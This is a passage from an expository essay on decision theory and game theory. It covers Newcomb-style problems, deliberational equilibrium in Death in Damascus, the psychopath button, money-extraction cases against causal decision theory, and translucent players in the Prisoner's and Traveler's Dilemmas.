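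Bea's inference also depends on how little she knows about Ann. If Bea knew the inclination that the predictor had detected, Ann's act would give her no further evidence about the prediction, just as it would give Ann none if Ann knew her own inclination.

### The well-wisher argument

A friend of both women values their dollars equally. If she has looked into the opaque box, she wants Ann to take the $1,000, because that adds $1,000 to the women's total whether the box is full or empty. If she has not looked, she hopes to hear that Ann left the $1,000, because she would then expect their total to be $900,000 instead of $101,000.

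Both attitudes fit the same facts. Suppose there are 100 pairs like Ann and Bea, and half of the choosers leave the money.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average total per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who leave the $1,000 | 45 pairs get $1,000,000 | 5 pairs get $0 | $900,000 |
| 50 who take the $1,000 | 5 pairs get $1,001,000 | 45 pairs get $1,000 | $101,000 |

Among pairs with a full box, those whose chooser took the money are $1,000 ahead of those whose chooser left it, and the same is true among pairs with an empty box. But over all 100 pairs, those whose chooser left the money are far ahead. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

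Two-boxers think Ann should follow the friend who has looked, for the same reason they would follow Nozick's onlooker. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, adds that the friend need not exist, because Ann can follow the friend's advice without hearing it. The chapter contrasts this with a puzzle about miners trapped in one of two shafts. Someone with full information would advise blocking the shaft the miners are in, but a rescuer who doesn't know which shaft that is cannot follow this advice and may do best to block neither.

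Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, states the general principle behind the argument. If an agent prefers A to B conditional on every possible answer to some question, she should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. He connects this principle to consistency over time. Suppose Ann registers her choice, learns what is in the box, and can then pay $10 to change her choice. If she follows EDT and cares enough about Bea, she will most prefer the plan to leave the $1,000 and not change her mind. But she cannot carry out this plan, because once she knows what is in the box, she will pay $10 to take the $1,000.

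The principle fails if "prefers" means "would be happier to learn", as the table shows. Schwarz accepts this but concludes only that the best news and the best choice are different things. Ahmed argues that the principle fails for choices too. Suppose a soldier can spend his money on armour or on drink before a battle. If a time-traveller told him he would die, armour would seem a waste of money, and if she told him he would survive, it would seem unnecessary. He would prefer drink in either case, yet he should buy armour while he doesn't know whether he will survive.

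Schwarz doubts that the soldier should prefer drink in both cases. If the soldier hears that he will die and decides against armour, he should think he will probably die from a blow that armour would have stopped, so his decision will look like a mistake. If he hears that he will survive, armour is still worth having if he cares about injuries. Schwarz also expects people's intuitions to divide over the soldier as they do over the boxes. If so, the example cannot settle anything.

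The cases also differ in that armour influences whether the soldier survives, while Ann does not influence what is in the box. A two-boxer could restrict the principle to questions whose answers the agent cannot influence, so that the soldier is not a counterexample. But a defender of EDT has no reason to accept a restriction that refers to causal influence. The well-wisher argument may therefore persuade few people who already reject the argument from dominance, although they must still explain why Ann should ignore advice that she knows is well informed.

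One-boxers might appeal instead to the friend who has not looked, since she hopes that Ann will leave the $1,000. But she need not advise Ann to leave it. If the predictor did not foresee the advice, and Ann will do whatever her friend says, then leaving the money on advice is no better evidence about the contents than leaving it for pay. The friend's advice is not evidence about the contents either, so even under EDT she should tell Ann to take the $1,000. Yet under EDT, Ann should leave it if she has to decide alone. A defender of EDT can say that Ann's own decision is a symptom of what the predictor detected and her friend's advice is not. A causal decision theorist will still find it odd that Ann should do the opposite of what a friend with the same goals, information and decision theory would tell her to do.

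### When Bea acts after seeing Ann

So far, Bea has only received the money or formed beliefs about it. Now suppose Bea can sell the contents of the opaque box to an outsider for $500,000 after seeing Ann's choice, but before anyone opens the box. If Ann leaves the $1,000, Bea expects the box to contain $900,000 on average and doesn't sell. If Ann takes the $1,000, Bea expects only $100,000 and sells. Ann's choice now affects whether Bea sells, though it still doesn't affect what is in the box.

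This gives Ann a reason that counts under CDT. Leaving the $1,000 is worth w × p × 1,000,000, and taking it is worth 1,000 + w × 500,000. If her credence p that the box is full is 0.9, she should leave the money when w is above 0.0025, so that Bea does not sell a box that is probably full. EDT has the same threshold here. If p is 0.1, CDT favours taking the money, which leads Bea to sell a box that is probably empty. The answer depends on p, which may change as Ann notices which option she is leaning towards.

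In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models in which people choose one after another and can learn from the choices made before theirs. Suppose Ann, Bea and many others are queuing to choose between two restaurants, one of which is better. At the start, each restaurant is equally likely to be the better one. Everyone has a private tip that is right two times in three, and the tips are independent given which restaurant is better. Each person sees the choices of everyone ahead of her but not their tips, and follows her own tip if her evidence is evenly balanced.

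Ann's tip favours the restaurant on the left, so she goes there with a credence of 2/3 that it is better. Bea can infer Ann's tip from Ann's choice. If Bea's tip also favours the left, the odds are 4 to 1 that the left restaurant is better, and she goes there. If her tip favours the right, the two tips cancel out and she follows her own. Either way, Bea's choice reveals her own tip.

Suppose both women go left. The third person, Cal, starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the left. A tip for the right would only reduce them to 2 to 1, so he goes left whatever his tip. The people behind him can work this out, so they learn nothing from his choice. They start with the same odds as he did and go left too. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own information and follow those ahead of them.

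The first two tips are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they differ, the third person is back in Ann's position and the process starts again. One cascade in five therefore ends at the worse restaurant, however long the queue is. If 101 people instead pooled their tips and followed the majority, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

Ann's choice is evidence for the people behind her, and it also influences what they do. Suppose Bea's tip favours the left. If Ann had gone right, Bea would still have gone left, and Cal would then have followed his own tip. This influence gives people in the queue a reason to consider those behind them, under both CDT and EDT.

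Suppose Ann and Bea have gone left and Cal's tip favours the right. He has a 2/3 chance of reaching the better restaurant if he goes left and a 1/3 chance if he goes right. But if he goes right, and the others take this unexpected choice as a sign of his tip, people behind him start to use their own tips again. From his point of view, those far back in the queue would then have a 4/5 chance instead of 2/3. Each of them gains 2/15 and Cal loses 1/3. If he cares about them as much as about himself, three such people are enough to justify going right.

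If a curtain hid his choice from the queue, Cal would have no such reason under either theory. He could not influence the people behind him, and since he already knows his tip, he would learn nothing more about the restaurants or their tips from his choice. But in the original case, hiding Ann's choice from Bea would not change either theory's recommendation. If Ann cares enough about Bea, EDT still recommends leaving the $1,000, because Ann herself learns about the box from her own choice.

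## Predictions that change while one deliberates

As a player in Newcomb's problem leans towards taking both boxes, her credence that the million is there falls, but CDT still favours taking both. When neither act dominates the other, a change in an agent's credence about what the predictor predicted can change which act CDT favours. CDT may then favour one act when she starts deliberating and the other once she is about to do the first.

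### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper illustrated this with an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death, looking surprised, says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death at his door. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Suppose the man knows that Death chose a city weeks ago, based on a reliable forecast of where the man would be, and that the man will survive only if he is in the other city.

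In the original story, the two cities are equally good places to be. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) mentions a variant that adds a reason not to travel. Suppose life is worth 10, the trip subtracts 1, and the forecast is right 90% of the time, whichever city the man chooses.

| | Death expects him in Damascus | Death expects him in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
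| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Under EDT, he should stay, because staying has a value of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and going has a value of 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. He will probably die either way, and staying spares him the journey.

Under CDT, the answer depends on where he thinks Death is going, which depends on where he expects to go himself. If q is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, his credence that Death expects him there is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q.

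| Credence that he will go | Credence that Death expects him in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 1 | 8 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| 43.75% | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 0.66 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 9 | 0 |

Whether he is fairly sure he will stay or fairly sure he will go, the other option looks better. The two options look equally good when his credence that Death expects him in Aleppo is 0.45, which happens when he is 43.75% inclined to go.

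The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which an agent becomes more inclined towards acts that currently look better than her overall expectation. If the man adjusts his inclination in small steps, it settles at 43.75%. If he adjusts it in large steps, it may swing back and forth, but it still settles there if the swings shrink. He then has no reason to lean further either way, a state philosophers call a deliberational equilibrium.

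The equilibrium depends on how accurate Death's predictions are. At 60% accuracy, the man settles on a 25% probability of leaving. Below 55%, staying looks better to him whichever way he is leaning, so the instability disappears.

### Ratifiable acts and mixed strategies

Richard Jeffrey's 1983 test of ratifiability uses only the first and last rows of such a table. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who knows she will choose it. Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, and neither act is ratifiable in Death in Damascus.

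An act can be ratifiable and still pay less than another. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a choice between a red, a green and a transparent box, with these contents:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

Suppose the predictor is never wrong. Someone who knows she will take the red box should prefer the green one, and someone who knows she will take the green box should prefer the transparent one. Only the transparent box is ratifiable, and it pays £100. A follower of EDT takes the red box and gets £120.

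In another equilibrium, she is two-thirds inclined to take red and one-third inclined to take green. Under CDT, both boxes are then worth £110, though she will average about £103. CDT needs a further principle to choose between this state and the transparent box. Schwarz would allow only the equilibria that are best by some measure.

Ratifiability resembles the condition for a Nash equilibrium, in which a player's strategy must still be best when her opponent anticipates it. Suppose Death were an opponent who picked a city to catch the man. Neither could settle on one city, because the other would exploit that choice. In equilibrium, the man would go to Aleppo with probability 0.5, which makes both cities equally good for Death, and Death would go to Aleppo with probability 0.45, which makes both equally good for the man.

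The man's deliberation also ends with a credence of 0.45 that he would meet Death in Aleppo, but here Death is following a forecast instead of trying to outguess him. The credence results from the man's inclination of 43.75%, which is a belief about what he will do and doesn't require a coin or a die. If he did have a coin that Death couldn't predict, tossing it would be ratifiable in the original story, which has no cost of travel, as William Harper argued in 1986. Paul Weirich had already imagined a Death who would know about the coin and hunt the man down wherever he was.

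Causal decision theorists disagree about what the equilibrium requires. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. He thinks that she must be in equilibrium when she decides, and that acting from that state amounts to performing a mixed act. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many cases this view relies on a wrong calculation of expected utility, and tentatively defends an alternative from James Joyce. Joyce requires an agent to use all the free information she has, including what she learns by noticing her own inclinations. She therefore keeps deliberating until she reaches equilibrium, and may then pick any of the tied acts.

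Armendt thinks CDT needs neither requirement. It recommends whichever act is best by the agent's current credences, so a man who is 20% inclined to go when he has to decide should go. Deliberation takes time, and in practice Armendt advises anyone who sees where it is heading to "just pick". That seems sensible, since few people could calculate an equilibrium in a more complicated case.

Jeffrey relied on final credences in his own version of the tickle defence, according to which EDT favours taking both boxes. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) describes an obstacle that Skyrms found. Suppose the player's choice indicates less about the million as she becomes surer what she will choose. While she is undecided, EDT favours one box, so she leans that way. She stops when the million is only 0.001 more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. If this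 difference is 0.8 when she is evenly divided and shrinks in proportion to q(1 − q), where q is now her credence that she will take both boxes, she stops when q is about 0.03%, almost certain that she will take one box.

Huttegger drops one of Skyrms's assumptions and finds plausible models in which deliberation under EDT does lead to taking both boxes. EDT and CDT then conflict only if the agent expects to be less than fully effective at carrying out her decisions.

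### The psychopath button

In 2007, Andy Egan described a man, Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Paul would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Most people think he should not press it.

Suppose pressing is worth 10 to Paul if he is not a psychopath and −90 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.91 given that he presses and 0.01 given that he does not. Under EDT, pressing has a value of 0.09 × 10 − 0.91 × 90 = −81. But if he starts out nearly certain that he won't press, his credence that he is a psychopath is about 0.01. Under CDT, pressing then has a value of about 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9, so CDT seems to require him to press, even though doing so will almost certainly kill him.

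The usual reply is that CDT has to use the credences Paul holds at the end of his deliberation. As he becomes more inclined to press, he should become more worried that he is a psychopath. The two options are equally good when his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.1, which happens when he is 10% inclined to press. Schwarz concludes that CDT does not imply that a rational agent would decide to press. Paul should instead end up undecided and unsure whether he is a psychopath.

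Armendt gives a similar reply to another of Egan's cases. Mary is considering shooting a rival, but most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Egan describes CDT as choosing the act with the best expected outcome, holding fixed the agent's initial views about the causal structure of the world. Armendt answers that CDT uses the agent's current views. He also suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping deliberation after one step. Mary sees that if she prefers to shoot, she probably has the lesion. But if she therefore decides not to shoot, she probably doesn't have it, and shooting looks good again.

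However, the reply doesn't make pressing the button irrational. At equilibrium the options are tied, and both Joyce and Armendt would let Paul pick either. If he picks pressing, he should immediately expect to die, so anyone who thinks pressing is plainly wrong will still object to the reply.

Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem does not already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also argues from what causal decision theorists already accept about Newcomb's problem that Egan's psychopath button is no counterexample. This seems right insofar as two-boxers already accept choosing an act that is evidence of a bad outcome. But two-boxing is better whatever the box holds, whereas pressing the button could turn out worse for Paul than not pressing it.

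### Paying for a box that is probably empty

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which the instability costs money. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither, and cares only about his expected gain. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

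If he buys a box, there is a 25% chance that it holds $3. It is worth 75 cents on average but costs $1, so under EDT he declines.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted he would buy the first or the second box, and p₀ his credence that she predicted neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 0.5 or more. A box that is full with probability 0.5 is worth $1.50, so under CDT he expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying the box more likely to be full. He buys it and loses 25 cents on average. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

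Using his final credences does not help him, because if he ends his deliberation equally inclined towards each box, each still looks worth at least $1.50. He also cannot give Lewis's reply to the argument from riches, that two-boxers never had the chance of a million, because he could have declined and lost nothing.

In an extended version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A buyer who knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday expects to lose 25 cents then, so he pays. He loses 20 cents for certain, though he could have kept his money by refusing both offers. EDT would also advise him to pay on Monday, because the expected loss comes from what he will do on Tuesday.

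The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection a causal decision theorist might raise that nobody could predict him well enough. At 55% accuracy, she could put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He would expect to gain at least 5 cents but would lose 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with its source code can predict it perfectly.

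The buyer might toss a coin instead. If the seller cannot predict the toss, he gains 50 cents on average, and tossing the coin is his only ratifiable option. But under CDT the coin is never strictly better than every other option, so a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically still follows CDT and still loses. The seller could also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Under CDT the buyer should then not toss it, so he chooses without it and loses as before.

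Others might accept Monday's loss as a consequence of evaluating a choice differently at different times. CDT already recommends paying to commit to one-boxing before the prediction and taking both boxes afterwards. EDT is similarly inconsistent if both boxes are transparent, since it favours committing to one box before seeing the contents but not after. But in both cases the agent loses influence over the contents or learns what they are in the meantime, and nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday.

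Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider modifying CDT so that an agent follows the plan he would have chosen in advance. The buyer would then refuse Monday's offer, but he would still lose on average when the boxes are the only offer. The rule also has to specify when the plan would have been made. If a person had a trivial choice to make before a predictor examined him, such as whether to eat a peppermint, the plan he would have made then might commit him to one-boxing days later.

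A more promising change lets the buyer use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. He considers one distribution on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is, and judges each purchase by its worst case. He then declines both boxes, but still takes two boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better on every distribution. This means giving up the standard assumption that a rational agent has a single credence in each possibility. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their case as a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT, but given this variant, the case need not be a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

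### Newcomb insurance

Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem (2014) adds a bet to Newcomb's problem. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before opening anything, the player must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The table gives the total payoffs.

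| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the prediction was, taking two boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong beats taking one box and betting that it was right by $50. Taking one box and betting that it was wrong beats taking two and betting that it was right by the same amount. So a player who uses CDT to choose a plan for both stages will plan to bet that the predictor was wrong. But if the predictor is right 80% of the time, then once she has chosen her boxes, betting that it was right gains her $5 on average, and both theories recommend that bet. She therefore ends up with one of the plans that CDT rejected. Ahmed uses this against the two-boxers' complaint that a one-boxer could have done better, since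 someone who follows CDT could now have done better too.

Neal argues that no ordinary predictor could set up this problem. Suppose a player wants to follow one of the two undominated plans. The more she leans towards taking two boxes, the better taking one looks, and vice versa. Neal imagines a display that shows her current choice, a switch that changes it, and a timer that makes it final at a moment she can't foresee. She would keep changing her mind, so her final choice would be effectively random.

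At equilibrium, she thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If her final choice is unrelated to the prediction, the predictor is right only half the time, but the problem requires accuracy above 75%. To do better, it would have to foresee exactly when she will press the switch, which might depend on whether she is thinking about dinner or fidgeting in her chair. Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could do this.

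If the simulation is conscious, as in Neal's case for one-boxing under CDT, her choice may determine what goes into the box, so "Take one, bet right" is no longer dominated. If the simulation is also nearly perfect, this plan is the only ratifiable one and has an expected value close to $125, so CDT and EDT both recommend it. Neal doubts that even a nearly perfect simulation is possible, because a person's wavering could magnify the smallest error in it.

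The same doubt applies to Death's forecast, if the man keeps changing his mind until he leaves. But some people who face an unstable problem do not waver. Ahmed also considers a player who knows from the start that she will bet on the predictor being right. If she first thinks it probably predicted one box, she leans towards one box, which makes her more confident of that prediction, so she has no reason to change her mind. Her choice depends on her first guess, and a predictor might be able to foresee that without simulating all her thoughts. Neal objects that a careful thinker should not let a first impression settle the matter. Neal's argument is about human players, though. A deterministic program may change its tentative choice many times, but anyone with a copy can run it to see its final choice.

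## What the other player would do if one chose differently

As the man in Damascus leaned towards Aleppo, he became more confident that Death was going there, but he never supposed that Death would change plans because of him. Game theorists usually make the same assumption about players who choose at the same time, that if one player chose differently, the others would still do what they are doing. The assumption matters because a player checks whether a strategy is best for her by comparing it with strategies she will not use, and the comparison depends on what the others would do if she used them.

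### The assumption behind a best reply

A best reply is a strategy with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes about the others. Let s be Row's strategy, t a strategy that Column might use, μ(t) her credence that he uses it, and u(s, t) her payoff. Then s is a best reply if, for every other strategy s′ she could use,

Σ μ(t) × u(s, t) ≥ Σ μ(t) × u(s′, t)

The same credences, μ, appear on both sides. The left side is what Row expects from the strategy she intends to use, and the right side is what she would get on average if she switched. Using μ for both amounts to assuming that if Row had chosen otherwise, Column's choice would not have changed.

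What Column would do if Row chose differently matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −2, mutual defection gives each −5, and a lone defector gets −1 while the cooperator gets −10. Suppose Row intends to cooperate and is 90% confident that Column will too. Her expected payoff is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−10) = −2.8. If Column would do the same whatever she did, defecting would give her 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4, so cooperating is not a best reply.

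In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker (1996) observes that counterfactual possibilities are implicit in the cells of a payoff matrix, but that much of the reasoning about them is left to informal commentary. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno quotes a similar remark from 1995 by the game theorist Robert Aumann, that in a game "you must consider what other people would do if you did something different".

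Bonanno starts from the standard model of players' beliefs, a set of states that each specify what every player has decided to do and which states each player considers possible. At one state, Row might cooperate and believe that Column cooperates. But the model does not specify what she thinks would happen if she defected, so it doesn't determine whether cooperating is rational for her. Bonanno therefore adds a selection function, taken from Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories of conditionals. For each state and each supposition, the function picks out the most similar states in which the supposition is true. "If Row defected, Column would cooperate" is true if Column cooperates in the most similar states in which Row defects.

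Logic alone does not determine which states are most similar to the actual one. Suppose two players each want to match the other, and Row plays A because she believes Column will play A. In the most similar state in which she plays B, she might still believe that Column will play A and be acting irrationally, or she might still be rational and think that Column could play B. Either her belief or her rationality has to change, and the usual theory assumes that her rationality does.

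Under the independence assumption, when Row supposes she uses a different strategy, she considers the same strategies of Column's possible as before. According to Bonanno, Hyun Song Shin adopted a version of this assumption as an axiom in 1992. In 2006, Oliver Board left open what a player might believe about the effects of switching strategies. He proved that his definition of a rational choice agrees with the standard one exactly when players believe their choices are independent in this sense.

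Whether a player's choice is rational depends on what she believes the other player would do, even if that belief is false. Bonanno imagines that Column is a computer that will receive Row's choice and copy it. Row would then do better by cooperating than by defecting. But if she believes that Column will defect whatever she does, it is rational for her to defect.

### Similarity and response

Row might expect Column to match her choice either because she thinks he reasons as she does or because she thinks he would find out what she was doing and react. Stalnaker, in another passage that Bonanno quotes, says that in a simultaneous game one player's choice cannot influence what the others believe or do. This rules out a reaction, but Column might still reason as Row does.

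Stalnaker himself draws this distinction in a note about games with three or more players. The first player's choice has no influence on the second's, but a third player may still reasonably treat one choice as evidence about the other. In Aumann's 1987 example, two players went to the same business school, and a third does not know what it teaches. She thinks they will probably act alike, though she cannot guess how.

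Bonanno argues that if the third player may reason this way about the other two, the first may reason the same way about herself and the second. Her choice and the second player's could have a common cause, as Wolfgang Spohn assumes in his theory of dependency equilibria. Bonanno concludes that a player who expects the other player to match her choice, whatever it is, may have farfetched beliefs, but not necessarily irrational ones.

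This is a good defence of what Row believes, but a causal decision theorist can accept it and still defect, because Column would have had the same training even if Row had gone against hers. The table shows how Row would evaluate defecting in three cases. In each, she has a credence of 0.9 that Column cooperates if she cooperates, so cooperating is worth −2.8.

| What Row believes and how she decides | Credence that Column cooperates, used to evaluate defecting | Value of defecting |
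|---|---|---|
| He is similar to her; she follows CDT | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| He is similar to her and matches her nine times in ten; she follows EDT | 0.1 | −4.6 |
| He would notice a switch half the time and then defect; she follows CDT | 0.45 | −3.2 |

In the last case CDT favours cooperating, because defecting might cause Column to defect.

We can tell the two beliefs apart by imagining a screen that hides Row's choice from Column. The screen prevents Column from reacting but doesn't change how similar the players are. Or we can imagine that Row's hand slips and she presses the wrong button. She learns nothing from this mistake about a twin in another cell, who has not slipped, but a partner who can see the button might well respond to it.

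### Translucent players

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2018) develops a theory of simultaneous games without the usual independence assumption, under which the other players would keep their strategies if one player changed hers. The usual theory treats players as opaque in this sense. A player is translucent if she believes that others might detect a change in her strategy and respond to it.

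The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two firms, each of which can sue the other. Suing earns a firm a small reward r and costs the other a large penalty p. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board and believes a decision to sue would leak with probability ε. It also believes the other firm will sue only if it hears of such a leak. Suing therefore gains a firm r but costs it ε × p on average. If the reward is $1 million and the penalty is $20 million, a leak probability above 5% keeps both firms from suing.

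To describe such players, one needs a separate set of beliefs for each intended strategy and each possible switch. Capraro and Halpern (2018), in *Translucent Players*, express this by changing the definition of a best reply. A strategy s is now a best reply if, for every s′,

Σ μ(s→s)(t) × u(s, t) ≥ Σ μ(s→s′)(t) × u(s′, t)

Here μ(s→s′) is Row's credences about Column if she intends to use s but switches to s′, and μ(s→s) is her credences if she uses s as intended. If the two are always the same, this definition reduces to the standard one.

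Halpern and Pass derive these credences from a function much like Bonanno's. For each state, player and switch, it gives the one state that would result once everyone had finished reacting. The function is deterministic, but the states can include whatever Row is unsure about. Suppose she assigns probability 0.45 to a state in which Column cooperates and would notice a switch, 0.45 to one in which he cooperates and would not notice, and 0.1 to one in which he defects. If she switched to defecting, the first state would change to one in which both defect. Her credence that Column cooperates would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, as in the last row of the table.

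The function doesn't specify why Column would act differently. It could equally represent a leak or Leslie's belief that an exact double would have thrown stones if he had. The framework therefore shows what follows from a belief about a switch, but we need a separate argument to judge whether the belief is reasonable.

### Minimax domination

If players can believe anything about the effects of a switch, it may seem that any strategy could be rational. Halpern and Pass show that some still cannot. One strategy minimax dominates another if its worst possible payoff is better than the other's best possible payoff. In symbols, σ′ minimax dominates σ if

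min u(σ′, t) > max u(σ, t)

where the minimum and the maximum each range over all the strategies t that the other players might use. Ordinary dominance compares two strategies against the same t. Here t can be different on the two sides, because the others might react to a switch.

If σ′ minimax dominates σ, no beliefs can justify σ, because the best possible result of σ is worse than the worst possible result of σ′. If no strategy minimax dominates σ, a player can justify σ by believing that the others will do what is best for her if she plays σ and what is worst for her if she switches.

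Cooperating passes this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Best payoff | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −2 | −10 |
| Defect | −1 | −5 |

Defecting dominates cooperating in the ordinary sense but does not minimax dominate it, because the worst payoff from defecting, −5, is lower than the best payoff from cooperating, −2. The same is true in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

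Halpern and Pass's main theorem concerns common counterfactual belief of rationality. Under this condition, every player is rational, every player believes the others would still be rational even if she switched strategies, every player believes the others would still believe this even if she switched, and so on. She does not have to believe that her own switch would be rational. Halpern and Pass prove that a strategy is compatible with this condition if and only if it survives the iterated removal of minimax dominated strategies. Each round removes every strategy that is minimax dominated given the strategies that remain, until none can be removed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no strategy is minimax dominated, so cooperating survives. If a switch could never change the other players' strategies or beliefs, the same condition would give the standard result, and only defecting would survive.

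Repeating the test can eliminate more actions, as another game shows. Two players each announce 1, 2 or 3. Both receive the lower number, and a player who announces a higher number than the other gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 yields at most 1, while announcing a higher number yields at least 1.5, so the first round of the test eliminates 1. With 1 eliminated, announcing 2 yields at most 2 and announcing 3 yields at least 2.5, so the second round eliminates 2 and leaves only 3.

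Suppose both players intend to announce 2. Under the theorem's condition, Row cannot defend this by saying that if she switched to 3, Column would drop to 1 and leave her with 1.5. The condition excludes beliefs that her switch would make Column irrational, and no belief could make it rational for him to announce 1. Row has no similar problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because if Column learned that she was defecting, he would do best to defect too.

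Surviving this procedure is a weak requirement, because Row might still cooperate while Column defects if she is wrong about him. If both players know what the other is doing, each must get at least what they could guarantee themselves with a surviving strategy. Row can guarantee herself −5 by defecting, but cooperating with a known defector gives her −10, so only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain.

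The Traveler's Dilemma, which Kaushik Basu devised in 1994, has many more strategies. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage, and each may claim any whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays each traveller that amount. Otherwise it pays both the lower claim, but adds $2 for the traveller who made it and deducts $2 from the other.

If both claim $100, either could get $101 by claiming $99 instead. If both claim $99, either could get $100 by claiming $98. The same reasoning applies to every claim above $2, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2. Each step assumes that the other traveller's claim stays fixed when one lowers one's own. Without that assumption, this argument fails. The most a traveller can guarantee herself is $2, by claiming $2, and every claim could pay at least that much. No claim therefore minimax dominates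 another, so even $100 is not eliminated.

### How likely detection has to be

The theorem shows that some beliefs justify cooperating, but not how confident a player has to be that the other would notice a switch. Capraro and Halpern calculate this for a player who intends to cooperate. Cooperating costs her c and gives the other player a larger benefit b, while defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. She believes that the other player will cooperate with probability β, and that if she switched to defecting, he would detect it with probability α and then defect too.

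If she cooperates, she can expect βb − c. If she switches, the probability that he cooperates falls to (1 − α)β, so she can expect (1 − α)βb. Cooperating is at least as good when βb − c ≥ (1 − α)βb, which simplifies to

αβb ≥ c

The product αβ is the probability that her switch would cost her a benefit she would otherwise have received.

Suppose that cooperating costs a player $2 and gives the other player $10, and that β is 0.6 and α is 0.4. She expects 0.6 × $10 − $2 = $4 from cooperating and (1 − 0.4) × 0.6 × $10 = $3.60 from switching, so she should cooperate. If α were below one third, she should switch. If α were zero, no benefit would be large enough to make cooperating rational.

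The formula is slightly different for the prison sentences, because defecting saves Row one year if Column cooperates and five if he defects. Her expected payoff is −10 + 8β if she cooperates and −5 + 4(1 − α)β if she switches to defecting, so she should cooperate when β(1 + α) ≥ 1.25. If β is 0.9, α has to be at least 0.39. If β is below 0.625, she should defect even if Column would be certain to notice.

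The Traveler's Dilemma requires much less. Suppose that Row intends to claim $100 and thinks Column will claim either $100 or $2. If she undercuts him with $99, she gets $101 if he has claimed $100 and doesn't notice. If he notices, he claims $2 and she gets nothing. A detection probability of 1/101, about 1%, is enough to deter her from undercutting. She must also prefer claiming $100 to claiming $2, which requires only that β be a little above 2%.

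With a bonus and penalty of $50, undercutting pays $149 if Column doesn't notice and costs her $48 if he does. Now α has to be about 25%, and β at least 45%. For a general bonus b, highest claim H and lowest claim L, undercutting by a dollar does not pay if

b(1 − 2α) ≤ 1 + α(H − L − 1)

Capraro and Halpern give a different bound for α below one half. With a bonus of $2, their bound would allow a claim of $100 when α is zero, even though undercutting would then gain a player a dollar. The inequality here follows from the payoffs in their proof.

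They point out that people do claim less when the bonus is larger, and that their approach fits several other experimental patterns. In public goods games, where players contribute to a shared fund that grows before everyone gets an equal share, larger groups contribute more. Their approach fits this pattern because, in a larger group, more people could notice a player switching to not contributing, and each of them might stop contributing too. But they acknowledge that the same patterns are predicted by a theory in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, so these experiments do not show that people cooperate because they feel translucent.

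### Whether detection changes the game

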